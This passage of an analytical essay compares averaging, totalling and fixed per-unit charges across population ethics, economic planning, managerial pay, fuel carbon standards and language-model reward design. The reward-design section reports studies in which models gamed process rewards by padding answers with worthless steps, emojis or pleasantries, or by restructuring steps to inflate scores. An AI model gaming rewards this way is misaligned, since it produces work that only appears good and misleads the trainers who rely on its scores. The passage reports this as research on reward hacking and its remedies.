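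Hurka also asks why anyone should average across people but add across times, when the two calculations have the same form. An average utilitarian might answer with the separateness of persons: a good year can compensate someone for a bad year in the same life, but it can't compensate someone else. Hurka doubts that any relevant difference exists, and considers two further theories that average across both people and times. A3 averages over the moments in each life and then over lives, while A4 averages over the people at each moment and then over moments.

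| Theory | Is killing a happy person ever an improvement? | Is ending happy births ever an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A1: add within lives, average over lives | No, if nobody else is affected | Yes, if new lives would be below the historical average |
| A2: average at each moment, add moments | Yes, if the person is below the current average | Not if everyone would be happy |
| A3: average within lives, average over lives | Yes, if the person's future would be less happy than their past | Yes, as on A1 |
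| A4: average at each moment, average moments | Yes, as on A2 | Yes, if future years would be below the historical average |

On A3, someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and will now enjoy 900 should die, because the remaining years would lower the average for their own life. A4 can give a different answer about the same person. If they will remain happier than everyone else, and everyone else is becoming happier, A4 favours keeping them alive. (Hurka mentions two more theories, which add across people and average across times, and considers them the least attractive of all.)

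A1 is therefore the average utilitarian's best answer to the objection about killing, but it does not solve the problem of births. Grill tries to combine the advantages of A1 and A2 by averaging the lifetime welfare of people born in each period and then adding up the averages.

### Adding people whose lives are worth living

The simplest births to judge are those Parfit calls "mere addition," in which the added people have lives worth living and affect nobody else, and their existence involves no social injustice. He gives the example of a world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, with and without people in the Americas. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, states the principle that such an addition never makes things worse. Judging outcomes by average welfare violates this principle. If 100 people have welfare 10 and another 100 are added at 5, the average falls from 10 to 7.5, although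 nobody has lost anything and the added people have good lives.

Parfit sharpens the objection with two comparisons. In the first, Eve and Adam live wonderful lives and have no children, and the alternative is a history in which a billion billion other people live almost as well. He finds it hard to believe that the history with two people is better, but he doesn't find it absurd, because nobody in the larger population has quite such a good life. In the second, the billion billion people live in addition to Eve and Adam. Average utilitarians must still call the larger population worse, and Parfit finds this conclusion absurd.

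The best reply is that accepting mere addition leads towards the repugnant conclusion, as Parfit himself discovered. This is the conclusion that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of excellent ones. Suppose we start with a group at a welfare level of 100 and add an equally large group at 50 that never has any contact with it. If this isn't worse, suppose we then move both groups to 80. The worse-off group gains 30 and the better-off group loses only 20, so this seems to be an improvement. It follows that having twice as many people, all at 80, is not worse than having the original group at 100. Repeating such steps produces larger and larger populations with lower and lower welfare.

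The three averages are 100, 75 and 80. An average utilitarian can therefore agree that the change from 75 to 80 is an improvement, but reject the step that added people at 50, and so still prefer the original group. Greaves reports that many people are willing, on reflection, to give up the principle that mere addition never makes things worse. But she finds it puzzling how adding people who are glad to be alive and hurt nobody could make things worse.

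Nebel suggests a way to avoid blaming the parents. When comparing two outcomes, one can leave out everyone whose welfare is the same in both. A mere addition then compares the new people with an empty population. Since an empty population has no average welfare, neither option is better, and having the children is permissible but not obligatory. This would also remove the objection to creating future generations in Hurka's world without winter, because past people have the same welfare whether or not anyone follows them.

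The reply fails if the new people affect anyone else even slightly, including for the better. Imagine one person with welfare 10 and six possible newcomers with welfare 1 each. If the newcomers leave the existing person at 10, that person is excluded from the comparison and creating the newcomers is permissible. If they raise the existing person to 11, that person has to be counted, and the average falls from 10 to 17/7, or about 2.4. The addition is now worse, although everyone has a life worth living and the only person who already existed is better off.

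Parfit has a more elaborate case of this kind, *How Only France Survives*. In one possible future, people in every nation have lives well worth living, and the French have the best. In another, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and there is only enough antidote for France. The French are slightly worse off without foreign art and technology, but the billions of less fortunate people who would have been born abroad never exist. With illustrative figures of 60 million French people at a welfare level of 90 and 8 billion others at 70, the average in the first future is about 70. In the second, the French live alone at 85, so the average is 85. Average utilitarians would have to prefer the second future even though it is worse for the French and no better for anyone else.

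### Adding people whose lives are bad

The sadistic conclusion is the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones, when the existing people's welfare stays the same. Average utilitarians have to accept it. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 10. Adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 990/101, or about 9.80. Adding 100 people at 5 instead raises total welfare to 1,500 but lowers the average to 7.5, so average utilitarians must prefer adding the miserable person. The same is true with only five newcomers at 5, since the average is then 1,025/105, or about 9.76.

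In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) calls the name "Sadistic Conclusion" unfair, since people who accept the conclusion would still regret the existence of those who suffer. But he can't see how the conclusion could be true. One of average utilitarians' two main replies is that other theories also imply it. Greaves shows that it follows from theories that subtract a fixed positive amount for each person, and from some that give extra people less value as the population grows.

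The other reply denies that welfare can be negative. Gustafsson and Spears explain that negative welfare is welfare below a neutral level, and that a natural way to define this level is the welfare of someone who never exists. But someone who never exists plausibly has no welfare. Since ranking outcomes by average welfare doesn't require a zero point, an average utilitarian can consistently reject the idea of negative welfare, which the sadistic conclusion relies on.

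This reply is consistent, but it doesn't make the cases much easier to accept, because people at the bottom of the scale suffer just as much whether or not their welfare is called negative. In *Hell Three*, Parfit imagines a world in which sadistic tyrants torment nearly everyone else. The victims would kill themselves if they could, and the tyrants truthfully promise that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. Having these children raises the average, provided the tyrants are too few to raise it much themselves. For example, if ten people are at −10, adding 90 people at −9 raises the average to −9.1 but lowers the total from −100 to −910.

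Another of Parfit's cases raises the same problem for Harsanyi's argument. In Hell One, ten people suffer agony for 50 years. In Hell Two, ten million people suffer equally intense agony for 50 years minus a day. An observer who is certain to be one of the sufferers would choose Hell Two to avoid the extra day, although it contains almost a million times as much suffering. Nebel replies that self-interest doesn't settle what one may prefer, even when one is choosing for one's own sake. A rich man's granddaughter might benefit from his early death, but it would be wrong for her to prefer it. He admits that he can't explain why the preference for Hell Two is wrong in the same way.

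Nebel's proposed repair, asymmetric utilitarianism, ranks populations by average welfare when neither average is negative and by total welfare when both are. A population with a negative average is worse than any population whose average is zero or above. Under this rule, adding the 90 people at −9 makes things worse, because the total falls. The asymmetry also fits a common belief that there is no strong reason to create happy people but a strong reason not to create miserable ones.

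The repair doesn't remove the sadistic conclusion from good worlds. Starting with one person at 10, adding one person at −5 gives an average of 2.5, while adding six people at 1 gives about 2.3, so creating the miserable person still counts as better. Nebel doesn't regard this as decisive, because humanity can't continue without some miserable lives and any acceptable theory needs a criterion for when the risk is worth taking. That is true but doesn't explain why one should create a miserable person when the alternative is six people with lives worth living.

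Asymmetric utilitarianism also has an unwelcome implication for bad worlds. Ten billion people at −100 have a total welfare of −1 trillion, and 2 trillion people at −1 have a total of −2 trillion. Asymmetric utilitarians must therefore prefer ten billion lives of extreme suffering to 2 trillion lives that are barely worse than nothing. Nebel finds this repugnant, though less so than the original repugnant conclusion. Ranking the two worlds by ordinary average welfare would reverse the preference.

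## The case for maximising the total

Nebel's repair uses totals only for bad worlds, whereas total utilitarians use them for every world. Adding a person with welfare w changes the total by w, and removing that person changes it by −w, however well or badly everyone else is doing. The welfare level above which adding someone raises the total is therefore always zero, so an optimizer never gains by removing someone whose contribution is positive.

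The argument for maximising total welfare is that, as Greaves explains, the value an extra person adds depends only on that person's own welfare, not on anything about the people who already exist. *Population Ethics* describes the underlying idea as being that happy people are good, and more of a good thing is better.

On the total view, 100 people with a welfare of 10 each are as good as 200 people with 5 each, since both groups total 1,000. Most people accept somewhat lower average welfare in return for more people. Nearly everyone would choose today's world of about 8 billion people over a world with one person whose welfare was slightly above today's average. Total utilitarians also regard human extinction as an enormous loss, because it would prevent the good lives that could follow over billions of years. Someone who averages over every life in history would regret extinction only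 if those later lives would have raised the average.

A new person can lower total welfare by making others worse off, so maximising the total doesn't mean having as many children as possible. Suppose ten people each have welfare 10, and an eleventh with welfare 5 would use up resources and lower each of the others to 9.4. Adding that person would reduce the total from 100 to 99.

### The repugnant conclusion

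Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives at a welfare of 100 each, for a total of 1 trillion. Eleven trillion people at 0.1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 1.1 trillion. Total utilitarians must call the second population better. Raising welfare in the first population to 1,000 each doesn't avoid this conclusion, because a second population ten times as large would still have a higher total.

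In a harsher version, ten billion people live in agony at −100 and 21 trillion people live at 0.1. The total is −1 trillion plus 2.1 trillion, or 1.1 trillion again, so this world also has a higher total than the one with ten billion excellent lives. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion.

Those who accept the repugnant conclusion often argue that intuition is a poor guide here because people struggle to grasp very large numbers and to see how tiny amounts add up. That can't be the whole explanation, since it is also hard to believe that 11,000 people at 0.1 are better than ten people at 100. A more convincing argument is that readers may picture the wrong lives. A well-known example is a life with nothing in it but muzak and potatoes, which some philosophers argue wouldn't be worth living. If its welfare were −0.1, eleven trillion such lives would total −1.1 trillion, and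 total utilitarians would reject that world too. But this argument doesn't make the very repugnant conclusion easier to accept, because that world has ten billion people in agony however readers picture the other lives.

*Population Ethics* also suggests that people imagine themselves as members of the two populations and want to be in the happier one. Harsanyi's observer makes the same comparison, so if this explanation is plausible, it is a reason to distrust the main argument for averages.

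The remaining defence is that rejecting the repugnant conclusion requires giving up other attractive principles. The argument from mere addition leads to the conclusion without assuming that totals matter. Several theorems also prove that no theory can avoid it while satisfying certain other attractive conditions, all of which total utilitarianism satisfies.

Some rivals to total utilitarianism may not avoid the repugnant conclusion either. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson, 2021) shows that many theories thought to escape it do so only because the usual formal definitions exclude some repugnant cases. Average utilitarianism reaches a version of it when a miserable population already exists. If a million people have a welfare of −10, adding ten people at 100 leaves the average at almost exactly −10, while adding a million people at 0.1 raises it to −4.95. An average utilitarian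 must then prefer adding a million lives barely worth living to adding ten excellent ones. This weakens the case for switching to averages, although it doesn't make the original conclusion easier to believe.

### Economies in which a planner chooses the population

Economists usually measure progress per person, but counting the number of people as well can greatly change the result. Suppose a person's welfare is ln(c/k), where c is their consumption and k is the level at which life is neutral. Raising everyone's consumption by 1 per cent adds about 0.01 to welfare per person. Raising the population by 1 per cent, with consumption per person unchanged, adds 0.01 × ln(c/k) to total welfare for each existing person. If consumption is 20 times the neutral level, ln(c/k) is about 3, so a 1 per cent larger population adds about as much to total welfare as 3 per cent more consumption per person.

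A country whose consumption per person grows by 2 per cent a year and whose population grows by 1 per cent progresses at 2 per cent a year by the usual measure, and at the equivalent of 5 per cent when population growth is also counted. If consumption is only twice the neutral level, the second figure falls to about 2.7 per cent. The result depends heavily on k, which national accounts do not record.

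The next step is to let a planner choose the population. Boucekkine, Fabbri and Gozzi (2014), in *Egalitarianism under population change*, imagine an economy in which everyone lives for T years and produces a units of output a year. Each birth costs b, and the people alive share the remaining output equally. There is no capital, so having children is the only way to provide for the future. The planner maximises the sum over time of

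N^γ × u(c),

with later years counting for less, where u(c) is the welfare of someone who consumes c. Setting γ = 1 gives total welfare. Setting γ = 0 gives the average at each moment, which is Hurka's A2 with discounting.

A planner who maximises the average has no reason to spend resources on births, since they reduce consumption and population size doesn't count. Births stop, everyone consumes a, and the population dies out after T years. Boucekkine and colleagues call this case degenerate and set it aside. With γ = 0, the objective doesn't drop to zero when the last person dies, so the solution depends on how an empty world is scored. They note that requiring the score to be continuous would make extinction the solution, but they prefer not to add that requirement. The requirement would in effect credit the empty world with the last generation's consumption for ever. If an empty world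 scored zero instead, the planner would have a reason to keep somebody alive.

A planner who maximises the total may also choose extinction. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit a year, a birth costs 20 units, the discount rate is 5 per cent and u(c) is 2√c. By the paper's formulas, births stop at once if people live for less than about 14 years. For lifespans between 14 and 29 years the population shrinks towards zero, and for longer lifespans it grows for ever. Births are a bad investment when lives are short, because someone who dies before 20 produces less than their birth cost.

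When the population does grow, a total planner gives every generation the same consumption. Boucekkine and colleagues conclude that total utilitarianism need not be repugnant in a growing economy. But constant consumption can still be very low, so people may be poor from the start even though they don't become poorer over time. With a lifespan of 70 years and the same figures as before, the planner spends 97 per cent of output on births and leaves each person about 0.03 a year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, each person gets about 0.41, because a less patient planner invests less in future people.

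Models with capital give different answers. The economist Edgeworth claimed in 1925 that maximising total welfare leads to a larger population and lower living standards. Palivos and Yip found the reverse in 1993, according to *Assessing the Parfit’s Repugnant Conclusion within a canonical endogenous growth set-up* (Boucekkine and Fabbri, 2010). Under realistic assumptions about how willing people are to shift consumption between periods, a planner maximising total welfare chose a smaller population and faster growth than one maximising average welfare.

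This apparent support for total utilitarianism comes from where the model sets zero welfare. The usual welfare function is u(c) = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ), and realistic values of σ are above 1. With σ = 2, for example, welfare is −1/c, which is negative however much a person consumes. Since never existing counts as zero, the planner treats even the richest life as worse than none and prefers fewer people.

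Boucekkine and Fabbri look for conditions that produce the repugnant outcome, in which the population grows for ever while consumption per person falls towards zero. In the standard version of their model, population growth simply spreads capital over more people, and the repugnant outcome never occurs if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it can occur when the planner gives enough weight to population size and capital is too unproductive to keep up with the fastest possible population growth. Marsiglio (2010), in *Endogenous Growth, Population Growth and the Repugnant Conclusion*, also finds the repugnant outcome when fertility exceeds mortality and consumption is falling, and extinction when fertility stays below mortality.

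The outcome can occur even with σ above 1 if moderate population growth helps the economy, faster growth harms it, and either the planner is sufficiently impatient or capital wears out quickly. In this version, shifting the objective from total towards average welfare can make the population larger and falling consumption more likely. With σ = 2, a planner maximising total welfare lets the population grow only if the first percentage point of growth raises the net return on capital by more than one percentage point, while a planner maximising average welfare does so if there is any initial benefit. Neither objective therefore reliably produces the population its critics expect, which is large and poor for the total and small and rich for the average.

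### Adding up the scores of reasoning steps

In some machine learning systems, optimizers can choose the number of units. A language model solves a mathematics problem in written steps, and a second model, called a process reward model, scores each step. Training rewards the first model for some combination of those scores. If every step is worth 0.9, padding an answer from 5 steps to 20 raises the sum from 4.5 to 18 and leaves the mean at 0.9. The next table compares three rules for combining the scores when one step is hard and scores 0.5.

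| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| With three extra steps worth 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Without the hard step | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case of extreme padding. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, could solve 24.9 per cent of the problems in the MATH test. Training it with rewards for correct answers alone raised this to 30.6 per cent. When the reward also included the sum of the scores for each step in a solution, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data. The model had begun writing many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. One solution earned a total reward of more than 146, although no step could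 score above 1.

The reward model gave a score of 0.13 to a step containing only the word "nothing". The extra steps were worthless, whereas the extra lives in the repugnant conclusion are worth living by assumption. The failure therefore shows the danger of adding up scores that don't assign zero to worthless units. It leaves open whether units with real positive value should count.

*ProRL* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves that such lengthening follows from the objective. Suppose a policy stops with probability p before each further step, and the expected reward at step t is μₜ. The expected total is the sum of μₜ(1 − p)^(t−1), which rises as p falls whenever every μₜ is positive. With a reward of 0.9 at each step and a limit of 20 steps, the total is 1.8 at p = 0.5, about 7.9 at p = 0.1 and 18 at p = 0. Training therefore drives the chance of stopping towards zero. To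 prevent this, *ProRL* proposes centring the rewards so that the average gain at each step is zero.

Taking the mean is another obvious remedy, and *rePIRL* (2026) uses it to limit reward hacking. But Gao and colleagues found that padding could still raise the mean. When they repeated the last sentence of a correct solution enough times, its mean step score rose above the original's. The marginal rule explains how this can happen, since repeating a sentence that scores above the average raises the average.

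*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that models exploited the step count in both directions. In one version of the training, 40 per cent of the reward was the share of steps that the reward model judged correct. The model split simple arithmetic into many small steps, and a problem it had solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39. With one wrong step in each solution, the share of correct steps would rise from about 95 to 97 per cent. In another version, each step earned 1 or −1, divided by the number of steps. The model put its whole solution into a single step, which the reward model typically marked as correct, for a perfect score of 1/1. Both models raised their scores by changing what counted as a step, rather than by leaving out a hard step as in the last row of the table.

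In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to maximise the sum of the scores for each step in a solution. Performance collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average across five benchmarks had fallen to about 30 per cent, from 39.5 before training. The reward model gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and negative scores to mistakes in carrying it out, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. A sum protects against omission only while the omitted steps score above zero. The researchers replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step and padding can't raise its score.

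With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3 per cent, slightly above the 48.3 per cent it reached with rewards for correct answers alone. After 270 steps, however, it began answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scored each step without access to later steps, so it gave these pleasantries high scores, and the answers contained no hard steps that might have lowered the minimum. Supplying the correct answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best score to 53.3 per cent. *PRPO* (2026) also objects that the minimum ignores every other step. For example, a solution whose steps score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 is rated the same as one whose steps score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6.

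Cheng and colleagues also tried subtracting the average step score of the model's other answers from the score of each step. If two answers had the same total, the one with more steps then had more subtracted, and the model ended up writing everything as one enormous step.

Gao and colleagues still summed the step scores, but adjusted them first. Their Clip rule subtracts a threshold, chosen in advance, from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the three steps in the table score 0, 0 and −0.3. Extra steps at 0.9 add nothing, but leaving out the hard step still raises the total from −0.3 to 0, so the reward for a correct answer has to discourage that. Their Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and ignores the final step. The later scores cancel in the sum, so a solution of any length earns only the score of its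 first step. Together the two rules stopped the padding and brought the small model to 31.4 per cent, less than one point above training on correct answers alone.

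## The case for a fixed charge on each unit

Gao and colleagues chose the threshold in their Clip rule before training began, so the model couldn't move it by writing more steps. A fixed charge works in the same way but treats every unit alike, including those that score above it. The optimizer maximises the total minus a constant c for each unit, so N units with average a score

N(a − c).

Adding a unit worth w changes this score by w − c, and removing it changes the score by c − w. As with an average, a unit must be worth more than some threshold to raise the score, but here the threshold is c, which somebody sets in advance and which doesn't depend on the other members. If two options contain the same number of units, the charges cancel and the option with the higher total scores higher.

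With c = 0, the score is the total. Dinkelbach's theorem implies that a charge equal to the best attainable ratio picks the same option as the ratio itself. For the four people with welfare 9, 8, 7 and 4, a charge of 9 favours keeping only the person at 9, as the average does. That person alone scores 0, while the whole group scores −8. With a charge of 5, the whole group scores 8. Removing the person at 4 raises the score to 9, but also removing the person at 7 lowers it to 7. With a charge of 3, every removal lowers the score.

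The charge also stays the same when the optimizer finds a better option. In the jobs example, when the job at 8 an hour appears, the ratio's price for an hour rises to 8, but a fixed charge stays at 5 and job A still breaks even. This is an improvement if the worker can hire help at 5 an hour, because the new job doesn't change what an hour costs. If the worker has only 12 hours, the new job makes each hour more valuable, so the price should rise, as it does under the ratio.

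### Charging managers for capital

A company is often in the second position, because it can raise more capital at a price that investors set. Suppose a division earns 20 a year on capital of 100, a new project would earn 15 a year on another 100, and capital costs 10 per cent a year. The project would benefit the company, since it would earn 15 on capital that costs 10. But it would lower return on investment, which is profit divided by capital, from 20 per cent to 17.5 per cent (35/200), so a manager paid on that ratio would refuse it. Residual income, which is profit minus the cost of capital, would rise from 10 to 15, so a manager paid on residual income would accept the project.

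The ratio also rewards managers for getting rid of good investments. LibreTexts' *Using Residual Income (RI) to Evaluate Performance*, a textbook chapter, points out that a manager whose division earns 20 per cent has an incentive to shed any investment that earns less than that, even one that earns more than the company requires. Suppose the division has capital of 100, half of which earns an income of 12 and the other half 8, and the company requires a return of 10 per cent. Selling the second half raises the division's return from 20 to 24 per cent but lowers its residual income from 10 to 7.

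Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, write residual income as the return on capital minus the cost of capital, multiplied by the amount of capital. This is N(a − c), where N is the number of units of capital. They trace the idea to the 1770s and the term "residual income" to General Electric in the 1950s. From the late 1980s the consulting firm Stern Stewart sold a version called economic value added to more than 300 clients, including Coca-Cola and Siemens.

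Paying managers for profit alone causes the opposite problem. They invest too much, because accounting profit deducts interest on debt but no charge for shareholders' money. *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* (Balachandran, 2006) illustrates this argument, which David Solomons made in a 1965 accounting textbook. Suppose three projects of equal size return 20, 12 and 7 per cent, debt costs 5 per cent, and capital as a whole costs 10 per cent. A manager with no existing investments would take only the first project to maximise return on investment, the first two to maximise residual income, and all three to maximise profit. Firms that switch to residual income should therefore invest more if they used to pay managers for return on investment, and less if they used to pay them for profit.

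Balachandran tested this on firms that adopted residual income pay between 1986 and 1998. He identified 181 of them and could establish which measure 123 had previously used to set pay. Investment didn't change when he pooled the firms, but it fell at those that had paid for profit and rose at those that had paid for return on investment. In the comparison year before the switch, investment as a share of assets rose by 2.0 percentage points in the first group and fell by 0.2 points in the second. In the first year of the new scheme, it fell by 1.2 points in the first group and rose by 2.8 in the second. The difference between the groups remained significant when he added controls, but the change within each group was significant in only some versions of the test.

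This is good evidence that managers respond to the charge, but weaker evidence that companies benefit from it. The firms chose to switch, and Balachandran warns against using his results to argue for or against residual income. Hogan and Lewis (2005), in *Long-Run Investment Decisions, Operating Performance, and Shareholder Value Creation*, found that performance improved at firms that adopted pay based on residual income, but improved about as much at similar firms that had not.

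Residual income is also a poor way to compare managers whose divisions differ in size, as *performance measurement*, an article from the accountancy body ACCA, points out. A division that earns 12 per cent on 1,000 has a residual income of 20, twice that of a division that earns 20 per cent on 100, although its manager may have done nothing special. The ratio is more informative for that comparison, though it gives the wrong answer about the new project.

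### Limits on emissions per unit of fuel

In 2007 California's governor ordered a low carbon fuel standard, which limits the average emissions per unit of energy that fuel producers sell. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) showed that such a standard can increase total emissions, because a producer can lower the average by selling more clean fuel as well as by cutting sales of dirty fuel.

Suppose a producer sells q_H units of a dirty fuel that emits b_H per unit, and q_L units of a cleaner one that emits b_L. The standard s lies between b_L and b_H, and requires

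(b_H q_H + b_L q_L)/(q_H + q_L) ≤ s.

Multiplying out gives (b_H − s)q_H + (b_L − s)q_L ≤ 0. Each unit of dirty fuel uses up some of the allowance, while each unit of clean fuel creates more. If λ is what the producer would pay to emit one more tonne, then the producer supplies each fuel up to the point where

price = marginal cost + λ(b − s).

The last term taxes the dirty fuel and subsidizes the clean one, even though the clean fuel also emits carbon. A carbon price of t per tonne would instead add tb, which is never negative. Under a carbon price, the fixed charge falls on each tonne of carbon, and selling more fuel earns no credit.

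In one of the paper's examples, the dirty fuel has an emissions rate of 1 and the clean fuel 0.75. Their marginal costs are 2q_H and 40 + q_L, respectively, and buyers demand 1,000 − 20p units at price p. The first two rows below come from Holland and colleagues, and the third shows the same market with a carbon price of 4.

| Policy | Dirty fuel | Clean fuel | Total emissions | Emissions per unit |
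|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 8.4 | 30.5 | 0.94 |
| Average limit of 0.875 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 32.8 | 0.875 |
| Carbon price of 4 | 22.3 | 5.6 | 26.5 | 0.95 |

The limit lowers emissions per unit but raises total emissions. The carbon price lowers total emissions but raises emissions per unit, because in this market it cuts sales of the clean fuel by a larger proportion than sales of the dirty one. A regulator who looked only at emissions per unit would wrongly choose the limit.

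Such an increase is unlikely in practice. Holland and colleagues simulated the American market for petrol and ethanol under a wide range of assumptions about supply and demand. Total emissions rose in only one case, by 0.1 per cent, when the standard required a 1 per cent cut in the average and ethanol supply responded much more to price than petrol supply did. A 10 per cent cut in the average usually reduced total emissions by more than 10 per cent, and in one scenario by 45 per cent.

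The stronger objection to the standard is its cost. In the paper's main scenarios, cutting the average carbon intensity of fuel by 10 per cent cost producers and consumers between $307 and $2,272 for each tonne avoided. Carbon trading, which puts a price on every tonne, achieved the same reductions for $60 to $868 a tonne. The standard was more expensive because it raised ethanol's share of fuel from 2 per cent to around 40 per cent and gave no credit for driving less or sharing cars. Its political advantage was a lower petrol price. In the scenario with more responsive supply and demand, petrol cost $2.87 a gallon under the standard and $3.52 under carbon trading.

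A regulator can also fix the standard by adding a flat tax on all fuel. If λ equals t and the flat tax is ts per unit of energy, the combined charge is t(b − s) + ts = tb, which is the carbon price. The flat tax cancels the subsidy that producers earned by enlarging the denominator.

### Critical levels in population ethics

In population ethics the unit is a life, and c is the critical level. Critical-level theories rank populations by N(average − c), usually with c above zero. Greaves attributes these theories to Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, and to the philosopher John Broome.

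A fixed charge avoids several problems with averages. In Hurka's world without winter, people may go on having happy children as long as the children's welfare exceeds the critical level c, however much happier past generations were. Adding 90 people at −9 to ten people at −10 raises the average, but with c = 1 it lowers the score by 900. And since N counts everyone who ever lives, killing someone doesn't remove the charge for their life.

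A positive critical level also blocks the repugnant conclusion as philosophers usually state it. If c is 1, ten billion people at 100 score 990 billion, while any number of people at 0.1 have a negative score. But ten trillion people at 1.1 score 1 trillion, which still outranks the ten billion at 100. Greaves calls this the weak repugnant conclusion, and how bad it is depends on c. If c is 1, lives at 1.1 are only slightly better than lives barely worth living. If c is 20, lives in the larger population would have to be above 20, and many people would find that population much easier to prefer.

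But raising c makes the sadistic conclusion worse. With c at 20, adding one person who suffers terribly, at −100, lowers the score by 120. Adding 25 people with good lives, at 15, lowers it by 125, so the theory ranks adding the person who suffers as better. With c at 1, people at 15 raise the score, and only good lives between 0 and 1 lower it. It would take 203 people at 0.5 to lower the score by more than the one person at −100 does. A defender of critical levels therefore has to choose between a low level, which brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, and a high one, which counts many good lives as bad additions.

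In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley argues that every choice of critical level has implications that are hard to accept. He imagines two lives that differ by one gumdrop's worth of pleasure and one hangnail's worth of pain, with the critical level between them. Enough of the slightly better lives are then better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the slightly worse lives are worse than any population of awful lives. If the level is high, even the slightly worse lives are good for the people who live them.

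The same boundary produces an odd jump. If c is 4, one person at 4.01 scores 0.01, while a million people at 3.99 score −10,000. A single life without the hangnail is therefore better than any number of lives with it, even if all these lives are long and full of much greater joys and sorrows.

These two objections apply equally to total utilitarianism, which has its boundary at zero, so they give no reason to prefer it to a positive critical level. The sadistic conclusion does give a reason, because total utilitarianism never counts adding a good life as bad.

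### Ranges instead of a single level

Some philosophers replace the single level with a range. On this view, one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high for every c in the range. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and compare one person at 5 with three people at 2. At c = 0 the scores are 5 and 6, and at c = 4 they are 1 and −6. Neither population is at least as good as the other, so Thornley calls them incommensurable.

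A range for c that starts at zero avoids both sides of the dilemma. People at 0.1 raise the score when c is 0 and lower it when c is 4, so adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. No number of them can be better than ten billion excellent lives, and adding them can't be worse than adding someone who suffers. The jump at the boundary also becomes less extreme, because one person at 4.01 is better than one at 3.99 but not better than two at 3.99.

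The drawback of the range is what Broome calls greedy neutrality, meaning that lives within the range can cancel out real losses. If one person falls from 20 to 19 and another is added at 2, the score falls from 16 to 13 at c = 4 but rises from 20 to 21 at c = 0. The change therefore isn't worse, although it harms one person and adds a life that was supposed to be neutral. With enough extra people, the same holds for any loss. Thornley shows that, on this view, a wonderful population plus enough people who have a little happiness and no suffering is not better than a population in torment. Broome finds greedy neutrality troubling, while Wlodek Rabinowicz and others accept it. It seems a serious problem, because the theory can't rank happiness above torment, where the answer is clearest.

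Thornley's own proposal places the imprecision within lives, in how pleasures weigh against pains. He describes a child who must eat a hundred peas to get some jelly. The trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and that may still be true with one pea fewer. If there is no exact rate at which pleasures make up for pains, some lives containing both will be neither better nor worse than a neutral life. A life with some happiness and no suffering has nothing to trade off, so it can count as good whatever the rate. Thornley argues that this avoids sadistic conclusions and the worst forms of greediness.

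An optimizer has to choose something even when neither option is better under a range, so a designer who adopts a range also needs a rule for those cases.

### Setting the charge for users and tokens

A designer can usually base the charge c on what one more unit costs. Suppose the users of an online service bring in 5 a month on average, and each costs 1 to serve. Someone who would bring in 3 lowers the average but leaves the company 2 better off, and with a charge of 1 the optimizer recruits that person. If the charge is 0, the optimizer also recruits people who bring in 0.2, and the company loses 0.8 on each. If the charge is 4, the optimizer turns away the person who would bring in 3.

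Even where a market exists, the cost can be hard to know. Biddle and colleagues report that the median residual income of large American firms was negative in every year from 1988 to 1997. They suggest that strong competition or an overestimated cost of capital could explain this. For carbon, Holland and colleagues cite a 2005 review of 103 estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The median estimate was about $4 and the 95th percentile was about $95.

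For a language model, a common unit is the token, a word or part of a word. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a thousand tokens cost 1 cent. Each token then costs 0.0001 of the value of a correct answer. The table shows the expected score for four ways of answering a hypothetical question, with a correct answer worth 1.

| Charge per token | Guess (10 tokens, 10% correct) | Short answer (500 tokens, 60%) | Long answer (2,000 tokens, 90%) | Very long answer (20,000 tokens, 91%) |
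|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | **0.91** |
| 0.0001 | 0.099 | 0.55 | **0.70** | −1.09 |
| 0.0005 | 0.095 | **0.35** | −0.10 | −9.09 |
| 0.002 | **0.08** | −0.40 | −3.10 | −39.09 |

With no charge per token, the model writes 18,000 extra tokens to gain one percentage point of accuracy. At the right charge, it gives the long answer without those extra tokens, and at twenty times that charge, it guesses. A model trained to maximise correct answers per token would also guess, because guessing yields 0.01 correct answers per token and the long answer yields only 0.00045.

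Experiments have produced both kinds of error. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that without a reward for brevity, a model's answers quickly grew much longer. Giving brevity more weight than accuracy didn't fully solve this, because the accuracy reward jumped between 0 and 1 while the brevity reward varied over a smaller range. The nominal weight can therefore poorly reflect the charge the model actually faces.

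Many researchers charge for length only when the answer is correct. In the standard formula given by *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of L tokens earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0, where γ is the charge per token. If γ is 0.0005, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong one. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes how training with this kind of reward makes long correct answers less likely, and how accuracy collapses once answers become too short for the model to solve the problem.

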